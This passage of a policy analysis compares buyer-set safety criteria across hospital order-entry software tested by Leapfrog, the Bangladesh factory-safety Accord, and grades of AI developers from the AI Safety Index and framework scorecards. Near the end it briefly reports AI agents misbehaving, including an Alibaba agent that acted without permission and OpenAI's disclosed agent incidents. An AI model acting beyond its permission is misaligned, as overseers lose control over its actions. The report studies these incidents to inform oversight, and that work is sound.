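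Cost was part of the explanation. Managed Care estimated that a system cost more than $1 million to start and $500,000 a year to maintain. The Brigham's researchers estimated that theirs saved $5 million to $10 million a year, but other hospitals probably didn't expect similar savings, or they would have needed little encouragement from employers. Moran and Scanlon suggest that hospitals may have had no business case for the investment.

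Doctors also complained that the standards reduced their independence, productivity and income. One hospital respondent, quoted in *Leapfrog standards are hard for hospitals to meet*, called pushing them too hard one of the "fastest ways to the CEO graveyard". The American Hospital Association objected that other measures also make patients safer, such as marking where a surgeon should cut and using more hand gel. That is a reasonable objection to a criterion that gives credit for only a few practices, but neither of those measures prevents prescribing errors.

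### Two warnings in 2005

The first prominent warning came from a large teaching hospital. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel and colleagues surveyed 261 junior doctors, interviewed staff and watched them work. They identified 22 ways the hospital's system made mistakes easier. For example, doctors could mistake the quantities in which the pharmacy stocked a drug for recommended doses, and they had trouble seeing all of a patient's drugs together. The study's main weaknesses were that it recorded risks staff had noticed rather than injuries, and that it did not compare those risks with the risks of paper orders.

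Later that year, Han and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, reported on 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. In the 13 months before the hospital installed order entry, 39 of 1,394 children (2.8%) died. In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 (6.6%) died. After adjusting for other differences between the children, the researchers estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% interval 1.94 to 5.55).

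Critics blamed the way the hospital had installed the software. Staff switched over in six days, and the hospital moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. Doctors could no longer order drugs for a critically ill child who was still on the way to the hospital. Any of these changes could have delayed treatment, and comparing two periods can't separate their effects from the software's. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no significant increase in deaths in the intensive care unit of a Seattle children's hospital that had installed the same company's product.

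Better evidence on adults came in 2014, when Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues combined six studies that counted injuries caused by medication errors (*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*). Hospitals had about 47 such injuries with order entry for every 100 with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.31 to 0.71). Medication errors fell by a similar amount across 16 studies.

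The result supports Leapfrog's choice, but less firmly than the narrow interval suggests. Thirteen of the 16 studies only compared a hospital before and after the change, and hospitals often make other improvements at the same time. Most of the research was done in teaching hospitals. Nuckols and colleagues also left out studies of children, so their result does not settle what happened in Pittsburgh.

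One of their comparisons is awkward for Leapfrog because errors fell about as much with systems that gave no warnings as with systems that did, although only four studies covered systems without warnings. Part of the benefit may come from typing orders instead of writing them by hand.

### Testing the systems with imaginary patients

By 2008 hospitals were asking Leapfrog whether it should count electronic prescribing systems or "be measuring the quality of that adoption", in the words of its chief executive, Leah Binder. Binder gave Leapfrog's answer in *Leapfrog: Quality assurance required with CPOE systems* (2008). To meet the standard in full, a hospital now had to enter at least 75% of its drug orders by computer and show in a test that its software warned doctors about at least half of common serious errors. In the first year hospitals only had to take the test, and Leapfrog planned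 to publish scores from the second year.

A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, each with an age, diagnoses, allergies and test results, and admits them to its computer system as if they were real. A doctor or other prescriber then enters a list of drug orders for them and records how the system responds. Many of the orders are dangerous, and nearly all of those come from real cases in which a patient was harmed or died. The hospital's score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system warns about or blocks.

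*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) divides the warnings into basic and advanced. A basic warning might tell a doctor that a patient is allergic to penicillin. An advanced warning requires the computer to combine more information, such as a drug's usual dose and a blood test showing that the patient's kidneys are too weak for it.

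Hospitals run the test themselves and might be tempted to cheat. Leapfrog therefore limits the test to six hours and includes harmless orders to catch hospitals that report a warning for everything. It also gives each hospital a slightly different set of questions and audits the results. Each year it disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals for taking too long or reporting too many warnings on harmless orders.

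The first results showed that Leapfrog had learned little by asking whether a hospital had order entry. All 214 hospitals had the technology Leapfrog wanted, but their systems missed an average of 52% of the routine dangerous orders and 32.8% of the potentially fatal ones, according to Health Imaging. Nearly all the hospitals improved after adjusting their systems.

Leapfrog could correct its criterion without abandoning order entry. Easy revisions like this make a review clause valuable in the option-value model. But Leapfrog had known since 2001 that it needed a test, and a hospital that installed a system in 2002 had to wait six years to find out whether Leapfrog considered it adequate.

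### The effect of federal subsidies

In 2009 Congress set aside up to $29 billion over ten years to help hospitals and doctors adopt electronic records. The requirements for hospitals included using order entry with checks for allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Nuckols and colleagues report that the share of general hospitals with at least a basic records system that included order entry rose from about 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012.

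Leapfrog's surveys show a similar jump. The 2003 figure comes from Hillman and Given's *Hospital implementation of computerized provider order entry systems* (2005). The 2013 and 2018 figures come from Healthcare Innovation's *Hospitals Increase CPOE Use, but Problems Still Exist* (2014) and *Leapfrog Group Analyzes Hospital Data on CPOE, Bar Code Medication Administration* (2019).

| Survey year | Responding hospitals that fully met the order-entry standard |
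|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.7% |
| 2008 | 7% |
| 2013 | 43% |
| 2018 | 65% |

The standard became harder to meet during this period, because hospitals had to pass the test as well as own a system. Different hospitals also answered each survey. Even so, the timing strongly suggests that the subsidies caused the rise in adoption. Use of order entry grew by about one percentage point a year between 2002 and 2007 among the hospitals that Leapfrog targeted, and by almost nine points a year across the country once federal money became available.

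Leapfrog may still have helped by making hospital managers and officials familiar with order entry before the subsidies arrived. Most of the executives whom Devers and Liu's team interviewed said Leapfrog had raised national awareness of patient safety. Nobody has measured whether that awareness affected the law or made hospitals quicker to apply for subsidies.

The subsidies did less to ensure that hospitals set up their new systems well. The government required each product to be certified before installation, but its checks on products in use "were never effective", according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. Leapfrog's test did check products in use, so its influence is more likely to appear in how well the systems work than in how many hospitals have them.

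### Did the systems improve?

The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, and the average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%. Even in 2018, about a third of dangerous orders went through without a warning. Classen and colleagues found that scores for basic warnings rose from 69.8% to 85.6%, and for advanced ones from 29.6% to 46.1%. Hospitals scored highest on allergies, at 98.4%, and among the lowest on noticing that a drug was unsuitable for a patient's illness, at 33.2%.

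These averages do not show that the test caused the improvement, because hospitals took it voluntarily, the group changed every year, and software might have improved anyway. A higher score matters only if it means fewer injured patients. An earlier study found fewer preventable drug injuries in hospitals with higher scores, but hospitals that set up their warnings carefully may be careful in other ways too. Several of the researchers, including Classen and Bates, have been closely involved in designing or studying the test, and one of Classen's co-authors worked for Leapfrog.

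The strongest evidence of Leapfrog's influence comes from a change in its scoring. In 2017 hospitals that scored 50% or more received the label "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", while those between 30% and 50% received "Substantial Demonstration". A hospital with 49% is probably much like one with 51%, apart from the label. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) used this similarity to estimate the effect of the worse label on 2018 scores, with data from 1,183 hospitals.

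Hospitals just below the line improved by 8.44 percentage points more than those just above it. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.09 to 16.80, but the difference was statistically significant in 57 of the 60 versions of the analysis. The extra improvement was clear for basic warnings, which a hospital can often turn on within a year. The estimate for advanced warnings was also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

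Leapfrog published both groups' results, so the study measures the effect of getting a worse public label, not the effect of publishing scores. It also doesn't show that hospitals feared losing patients. Their managers may have disliked looking worse than their neighbours. If so, a group of buyers can influence suppliers by publishing a credible test, even if the test shifts little spending. The low pass mark limited that influence, because a hospital could earn the best label while missing half of the dangerous orders.

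Scores kept rising, and almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75%, though Leapfrog changed the test's content and scoring starting in 2020. For example, it dropped allergy warnings because nearly every hospital had them by then.

Co and colleagues also tested Medi-Span, a database of drug information that hospitals connect to their records software to generate warnings. With every warning turned on, it scored 94%. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged between 61.1% and 68.8% from 2017 to 2019. In 2018, Medi-Span with every warning turned on caught all the orders that were unsuitable for the patient's age, while the hospitals caught 22%.

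The 94% makes the product look somewhat better than it is. Two of the researchers worked for its maker, and a hospital that turned on every warning might see so many that doctors began to ignore them all. But the brand of records software explained only about 0.1% of the differences between these hospitals' scores, far less than the choices hospitals made when setting it up. In an earlier analysis by Classen and colleagues, which covered more products, the share was 9.9%. Choosing a better supplier would therefore have helped a hospital much less than checking its own settings. Companies that adapt an AI model to their own work have the same reason to test the version their staff will use rather than rely only on the developer's results.

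## Clothing brands and factory safety in Bangladesh

In May 2013 clothing brands began promising to stop using unsafe factories in Bangladesh, and they let trade unions take them to arbitration if they broke that promise. Leapfrog's members never made such a promise about unsafe hospitals. Unlike in the airbag and hospital cases, the danger fell on the workers who made the product, not on the companies that bought the clothes or the customers who wore them.

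Bangladesh exports more clothing than any country except China. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed. At least 1,138 people died, according to *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026), a statement by the International Accord, which now administers the brands' agreement. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that about 2,500 people were injured. The building had a permit for commercial use, but the extra factory space was illegal.

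### Two decades of voluntary audits

Bangladesh already had a fire-safety law from 2003 and a national building code from 2006. But officials told factories in advance when they would visit, and after finding a violation they had up to three years to return. Brands also checked their suppliers voluntarily. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) found that poor conditions and chronic violations persisted after more than two decades of such efforts. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, says the checks failed because brands controlled their own monitoring, kept it out of public view, gave workers no part in it and did not commit to paying prices that would cover safe working conditions.

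A binding alternative existed before the collapse, but only two companies had signed it. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed under public pressure after an ABC News report showed how little the company knew about its own suppliers, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). The other was the German retailer Tchibo. Gap negotiated for months and then refused because it did not want binding commitments. A conditional pledge would not have met that objection, since it only removes the fear of acting alone.

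The brands had plenty of warning. Boudreau, in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, calculates from labour organisations' records that at least 128 people died in Bangladesh's clothing industry in the year before the collapse. Most brands signed a binding agreement only after the collapse killed more than 1,100 people and campaigners turned public anger on H&M and then on its competitors. Forty brands signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

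### From inspection to arbitration

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is a seven-page contract that ran for five years. A committee of three union and three company representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports except in cases of clear misconduct or incompetence. Brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 each a year.

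If an inspector found that a factory had no safe way out in a fire, the factory's managers, its safety committee and the brands would receive a written report within two weeks. The inspector had to publish the report, along with any repair plan, within six weeks. The brands that bought from the factory then had to make it finish the repairs by a fixed deadline. If the factory closed for the work, it had to keep its workers on and pay them for up to six months.

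Brands also had to agree to prices that let their main suppliers afford the repairs, or help in another way, such as with a loan. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brand had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it. If a brand neglected its duties, a union could complain to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could appeal to an arbitrator, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's decision.

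A brand that had promised only to avoid dangerous factories could have kept its word by moving its orders to Vietnam. The Accord therefore required brands to keep buying at least as much as before from their main suppliers for two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable. Brands could still leave under that exception, but a factory owner had more reason to pay for a new staircase than if every customer had been free to leave. Under the sample AI pledge, developers risk losing a customer, but the buyer does not promise to stay with those that take costly precautions.

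The Accord was less strict about small suppliers. The factories that together made about 65% of a brand's clothes had to go through full inspection and repair. The rest needed only a limited first inspection, unless that inspection showed a high risk.

Subcontracting made the rule harder to apply, because a brand cannot cut off a factory it does not know it is using. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors. AI buyers face a similar problem when a software company does not disclose which developer's model its product uses.

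### A rival agreement without courts

Rappler (2021) reported that Walmart, Target, Macy's and other North American retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety because they did not want to risk legal cases at home. The Alliance had almost 30 members, according to the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018). It had far fewer members than the Accord but included the world's two largest retailers.

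The Alliance also inspected factories, demanded repairs and dropped suppliers that made too little progress. But its members' binding commitments were weaker, including those on paying for repairs, and members held each other to account without courts. Unions could not take a member such as Walmart to arbitration for buying from a factory that had missed its deadline.

Both groups reported that factories had fixed most of the faults. About six years after the collapse, the Clean Clothes Campaign reported that the Accord had identified more than 100,000 fire, building and electrical hazards and that factories had dealt with 89% of them. When the Alliance closed in December 2018, its final report gave a figure of 93% for its own factories. By then 428 factories had finished every repair, and the Alliance had cut off 178 others for lack of progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource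 Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018).

These figures do not show that the Alliance's softer terms worked just as well. The Alliance's percentage covered only factories still affiliated with it, so dropping the 178 worst performers probably raised it. Alliance factories that also supplied an Accord brand had to make the Accord's repairs anyway. A locked exit can also be more dangerous than a dozen loose wires, and neither percentage shows which hazards remained.

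### Two brands in arbitration

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that had signed the Accord, began arbitrations against two fashion brands. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the dispute was over whether the brands had made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had agreed to terms that made the repairs affordable.

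In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims, and both brands settled within five months. One of them agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The repair money averages at most about $13,000 a factory.

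The sum was small for a multinational company, but the unions could not have claimed it under a voluntary code. Because the brands settled, the tribunal never decided whether they had broken the Accord. It also kept their names secret, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) explains. Shoppers who cared about factory safety therefore could not tell which two brands to avoid.

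### Safety, wages and jobs

The cleanest evidence on safety comes from an experiment that Boudreau ran with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The Alliance enforced this rule at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories and delayed enforcement at the rest. Several months later, the first group scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of safety. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Boudreau found no harm to wages or employment, and could rule out a loss of productivity larger than about 3%.

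The gains came mainly from well-run factories. In badly run ones, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. After another four or five months, the overall difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The experiment tested only the committees, which cost little compared with strengthening a building. It was also too small to measure deaths.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, studied the whole industry by comparing garment workers with other workers, in the main exporting districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Garment workers' conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, and their wages rose by about 10%. The wage result is less certain, because their 2020 draft, which used a different comparison group, found that women's wages were about 20% lower three years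 after the collapse. The government also raised the industry's minimum wage in December 2013, so the brands' agreements can't account for all of the increase in pay.

*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) reached a more negative conclusion. It compared Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other cases chosen to resemble Bangladesh before the disaster. Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 than this comparison predicted, and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017.

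The 2020 draft by Bossavie and colleagues found that the number of registered factories fell after the collapse but saw no noticeable drop in total garment employment. This is compatible with the estimated 28.3% shortfall in employment if the industry would otherwise have kept growing. If employment stayed flat from 2013 to 2017, the shortfall implies that it would otherwise have grown by 39%, or nearly 9% a year. That is plausible for an industry that had grown by an average of 15.5% a year since the early 1980s. On this reading, the people who lost most were those who never got a factory job, and surveys of garment workers would miss them. But the estimate covers everything that followed the disaster, including the damage to Bangladesh's reputation, and nobody has separated out the effect of the repairs.

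Factories paid for most of the repairs themselves, according to the same draft, while buyers pressed them to lower their prices. Some raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed. Brands therefore seem to have honoured their duty to make repairs affordable less than any other part of the Accord. AI buyers who demand an expensive precaution could cause similar harm if only large developers can afford it.

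### The agreements since 2018

The first Accord expired in 2018, and brands and unions negotiated successors that year, in 2021 and in 2023. The expiry dates have worked like a review clause, but they also give brands a chance to leave or ask for weaker terms. During the 2021 talks, Rappler reported, an association representing the brands wanted an agreement that North American retailers would sign too. Workers' groups feared this would start a race to the bottom. The current agreement is still legally binding.

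In June 2020 the inspectors moved to the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi organisation run jointly by factory owners, brands and unions. Five years later, *Bangladeshi Factory Safety Monitor Admits Work is 'Not Without Its Challenges'* (Chua, 2025) reported labour groups' warnings that factory safety could slide back towards disaster. In April 2026 the International Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had not fixed all their hazards, 13 years after the collapse.

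Membership has nevertheless grown. In September 2026 the International Accord announced that 300 brands had signed. Together they buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and from Pakistan, where a similar programme began in 2023. According to IndustriALL, four brands, including Hugo Boss, have said they will not sign the renewed Pakistani agreement. The Bangladeshi agreement needs renewing after 31 December 2026, and IndustriALL's general secretary, Atle Høie, has asked whether brands will use the talks to "water it down".

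Other factories remain outside the system. At least 16 people died behind locked exits in a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur district of Dhaka. The International Accord lists this and other recent accidents in its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) and earlier notices, and believes none of its brands had named the Mirpur factory as a supplier.

### Why the rule was easier to write than one for AI

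The Accord is dated 13 May 2013, 19 days after the collapse. It could be written that fast because engineers already knew how to make a factory safe. The contract told the inspector to use recognised international or national standards, so it did not have to list the hazards. An engineer could then check whether a column was strong enough or a fire door opened, and the answer would still be right a year later unless someone altered the building. Inspectors of AI models have no settled standard to apply, and a developer may replace a model before the inspector has finished the report on it.

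The brands could also replace a supplier more easily than most AI buyers can. Bangladesh had more than 5,000 garment factories, so a brand that dropped one could usually place its order with another. A company that excludes one of the few leading AI developers may have no equally good substitute.

The technology was mature, so the Accord is weak evidence that buyers can write a good criterion while a product is changing quickly. It is better evidence that buyers may not commit even when the criterion is clear. Most of the brands did not want to be bound by a rule, although they already knew enough to write one. When Rana Plaza collapsed, the building code was seven years old and the brands had been auditing factories for two decades.

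The agreement that PVH and Tchibo signed before the collapse had too few members to prevent it. But the 2013 Accord was a modified version of that agreement, so the unions had terms ready when public anger made the brands willing to sign.

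## Safety ratings of AI companies as a buying criterion

AI buyers have no inspectors like those in Bangladesh's garment factories, so they depend on outsiders to piece together how each developer behaves. The best-known attempt is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, has published four times since December 2024. Buyers can use it to tell three leading companies from the rest. But if a contract requires a specific grade, small differences in marking can decide whether a supplier qualifies.

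### How the Institute grades companies

For the July 2026 edition, the Institute's staff collected evidence about nine companies up to 3 June. Most of it came from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters that outsiders rarely see, such as whistleblower protection. Five replied, but xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

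The staff sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas:

- Risk assessment: tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms: results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks: the companies' published policies on severe risks.
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
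- Governance and accountability: the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, and positions on new laws.

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each area. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six area scores.

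Equal weights let a high grade in one area offset a low grade in another. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B+ (3.3) for information sharing and a D+ (1.3) for existential safety, which average to a C+ (2.3). A buyer who worries mainly about catastrophe is unlikely to agree that openness makes up for the lack of a convincing plan to keep control of very powerful AI. No company has scored above D+ for existential safety in the last three editions, so requiring a C+ in that area would have excluded them all.

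The Institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in practice, so a good grade does not show that a product is safe to use.

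The Institute's ratings also reflect its own views. One indicator credits companies that endorse an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Some buyers will want careful suppliers but won't want to reward companies for supporting that ban.

### Scoring the frameworks alone

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is narrower, covering only the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published by October 2025. The team, from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and deciding who is responsible.

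A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't address, 50% if it addresses it with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. For example, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on outside audits for promising an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75% because its roughly annual review would check only procedures. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of its compliance with the framework as a whole, and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

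The overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. No company had stated in numbers how much risk it was willing to impose on society. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting what others already do.

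Both groups of assessors rated five of the same companies in late 2025:

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | 20% |
| xAI | D (1.17) | 16% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | 21% |

The two ratings agree about the top two companies but not about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues marked Google down for vague wording and gave Meta credit for describing in detail how a catastrophe might unfold. The Institute also counted research and testing, where Google was much stronger.

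The agreement at the top of the rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

A company's behaviour can also fall short of its framework. xAI promised to share the results of its safety evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document containing them. A draft of xAI's framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's hacking skills exceeded them. xAI removed the limits from the final version, published that August.

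Individual criteria from the study may be more useful to a buyer than the total score. For example, a buyer could require that an outsider check every year whether the supplier follows its own framework. That requirement is as easy to copy into a contract as the security ratings of the 1980s were, and a purchasing officer can tell whether a supplier meets it by reading one document. Based on their 2025 frameworks, Anthropic and G42 would have met it. OpenAI would not have, though it could have done so by changing a paragraph and hiring an auditor.

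### "Only from companies graded C+ or better"

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), seven experts graded six companies. The best of them, Anthropic, got a C, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. A company that had promised in December 2024 to buy AI only from developers with a C+ or better in the latest edition of the Index would have had nobody to buy from.

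| Edition | Companies graded | Experts | Graded C+ or better | Best company excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 7 | None | Anthropic (C) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 6 | Anthropic (2.64) | OpenAI (C, 2.10) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 8 | Anthropic (2.67), OpenAI (2.31) | Google DeepMind (C, 2.08) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 7 | Anthropic (2.66) | OpenAI (C, 2.28) |

The list changed with every new edition, three times in 19 months. A buyer that signed a contract with OpenAI in January 2026 would have had to end it in July because OpenAI's score had fallen by 0.03.

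A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If all seven experts had graded all six areas, each company would have received 42 grades, and raising one of them by a single step, such as from C to C+, would have added about 0.3 ÷ 42 = 0.007 to the overall score. Raising three grades by one step each would have kept OpenAI on the list. Because some experts skipped some areas, two might have been enough. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a buyer can't find out how much the experts disagreed. The Institute's July 2026 report also mistakenly lists OpenAI as a C+ in one sentence, though its tables show a C, and a supplier that had just lost a large contract would cite that sentence.

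OpenAI's rating may have fallen because the company behaved worse in those months or because the marking changed. Its grades fell for risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and rose for current harms and existential safety. The Institute had added two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use, where reviewers wanted stronger safeguards from Anthropic. Both count towards the current harms grade, which rose, so they don't explain OpenAI's lower rating.

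The change in the panel is a more likely cause, since two experts had left and one had joined. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment also dropped, from a B to a C+, although reviewers praised both companies' tests. In the December 2025 edition, the risk assessment grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all risen after two experts joined, and the Institute had not changed its indicators for that area. The three companies may have improved their testing at the same time, but a more generous panel would also have raised their grades.

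Some of the changes in grades did reflect conduct. Reviewers complained in July 2026 that OpenAI let outsiders finish testing a model only after its own staff had used it widely, and that its treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy. OpenAI's rise in 2025 is also mixed evidence of better conduct. Its governance grade improved from a C- to a C+ between the July 2025 edition and the next, but the Institute had moved lobbying from that area to information sharing. OpenAI was still lobbying against state safety laws, and reviewers told it to lobby less.

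The first change, Anthropic's rise from a C to a C+, coincided with a new set of indicators and a different panel. Anthropic had also run trials with human participants to see whether its models could help people create biological dangers, which its rivals had not done. Nobody outside the Institute can work out how much each factor contributed.

The order of the top companies was much steadier than the list of those that qualified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished first, second and third in each of the last three editions. A buyer that had required a C instead of a C+ would have started with Anthropic, added OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind that December, and dropped nobody. The ranking was less stable further down, where xAI fell from fourth to seventh in July 2026 and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. If the buyer had required only a D, seven companies would have qualified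 in December 2025 and four in July 2026.

A C looks like a good threshold only in hindsight, and Google DeepMind, with 2.01, is now very close to falling below it. A safer solution is separate thresholds for joining and leaving the list. For example, a supplier might qualify with 2.3 and keep its place until it fell below 2.0. OpenAI would then have stayed on the list in July 2026, while a company whose practices had collapsed would still have lost its place.

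The C+ rule would also have left the buyer with few alternatives when a supplier failed. Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, days after its release, because the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. A buyer bound by the C+ rule could still have turned to OpenAI that month, but not a month later.

### What companies promised and what they did

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that the risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer, and that a company slowing down alone would fall behind.

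The 2025 version of the promise already included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of danger, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

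OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they support a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

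In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

A buyer that bought only from developers that had promised to pause under set conditions would have dropped Anthropic in February, and by July would have had trouble finding any leading developer that still qualified. A buyer that bought only from developers that had delayed a model for safety's sake would have added Anthropic in November. Both criteria sound reasonable, but the first buyer would have concluded that Anthropic was abandoning safety and the second that it was unusually careful, based on two decisions made nine months apart.

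The delay is better evidence than a promise of what Anthropic is willing to give up, because a delay costs money. But it was voluntary, and a buyer can infer little from it about what the company will do next time, when a competitor may be closer behind. It was also short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If buyers rewarded any delay, developers could announce one whenever a model was already late.

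A buyer who relied on the Index would hardly have noticed the broken promise. Anthropic's overall score fell from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers liked the new policy's detail and its provision for outside audits, though one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". An average of many indicators will hide some changes that a particular buyer considers decisive.

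Buyers could deal with this by requiring suppliers to announce and explain every change to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies differ widely in how well they do this. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the pause commitment. In an earlier revision of its own framework, Google DeepMind changed a promise that its safety arguments "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary", without a clear justification. A buyer that learned of such a change within a month could decide whether to leave.

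### Should disclosure count against a supplier?

OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which its AI agents misbehaved. Buyers could treat the disclosures as a sign that OpenAI's controls are poor or that it is honest about its failures.

A rule that counted disclosed incidents would reward companies for not reporting them. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year and reports eight of them, while another has 20 and reports two. The rule would favour the second developer, which had twice as many incidents and hid most of them, and would give the first a reason to report less.

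Ignoring disclosed incidents would also be a mistake, since a company can be both candid and dangerous. The Index therefore considers incidents in two categories. A company can lose marks under current harms for what went wrong and how it responded, and can gain marks under information sharing for reporting it. For example, reviewers mentioned that an Alibaba agent had acted without permission, but credited the company with having "properly addressed it".

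A buyer could likewise never penalise a supplier for reporting an incident promptly, but treat it as grounds for leaving if the supplier conceals an incident it knew about or repeats one it claimed to have fixed. Buyers can check whether OpenAI has repeated incidents only because OpenAI published the first set. To compare companies fairly, though, buyers need all of them to report under the same rules.

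### Better evidence on the way

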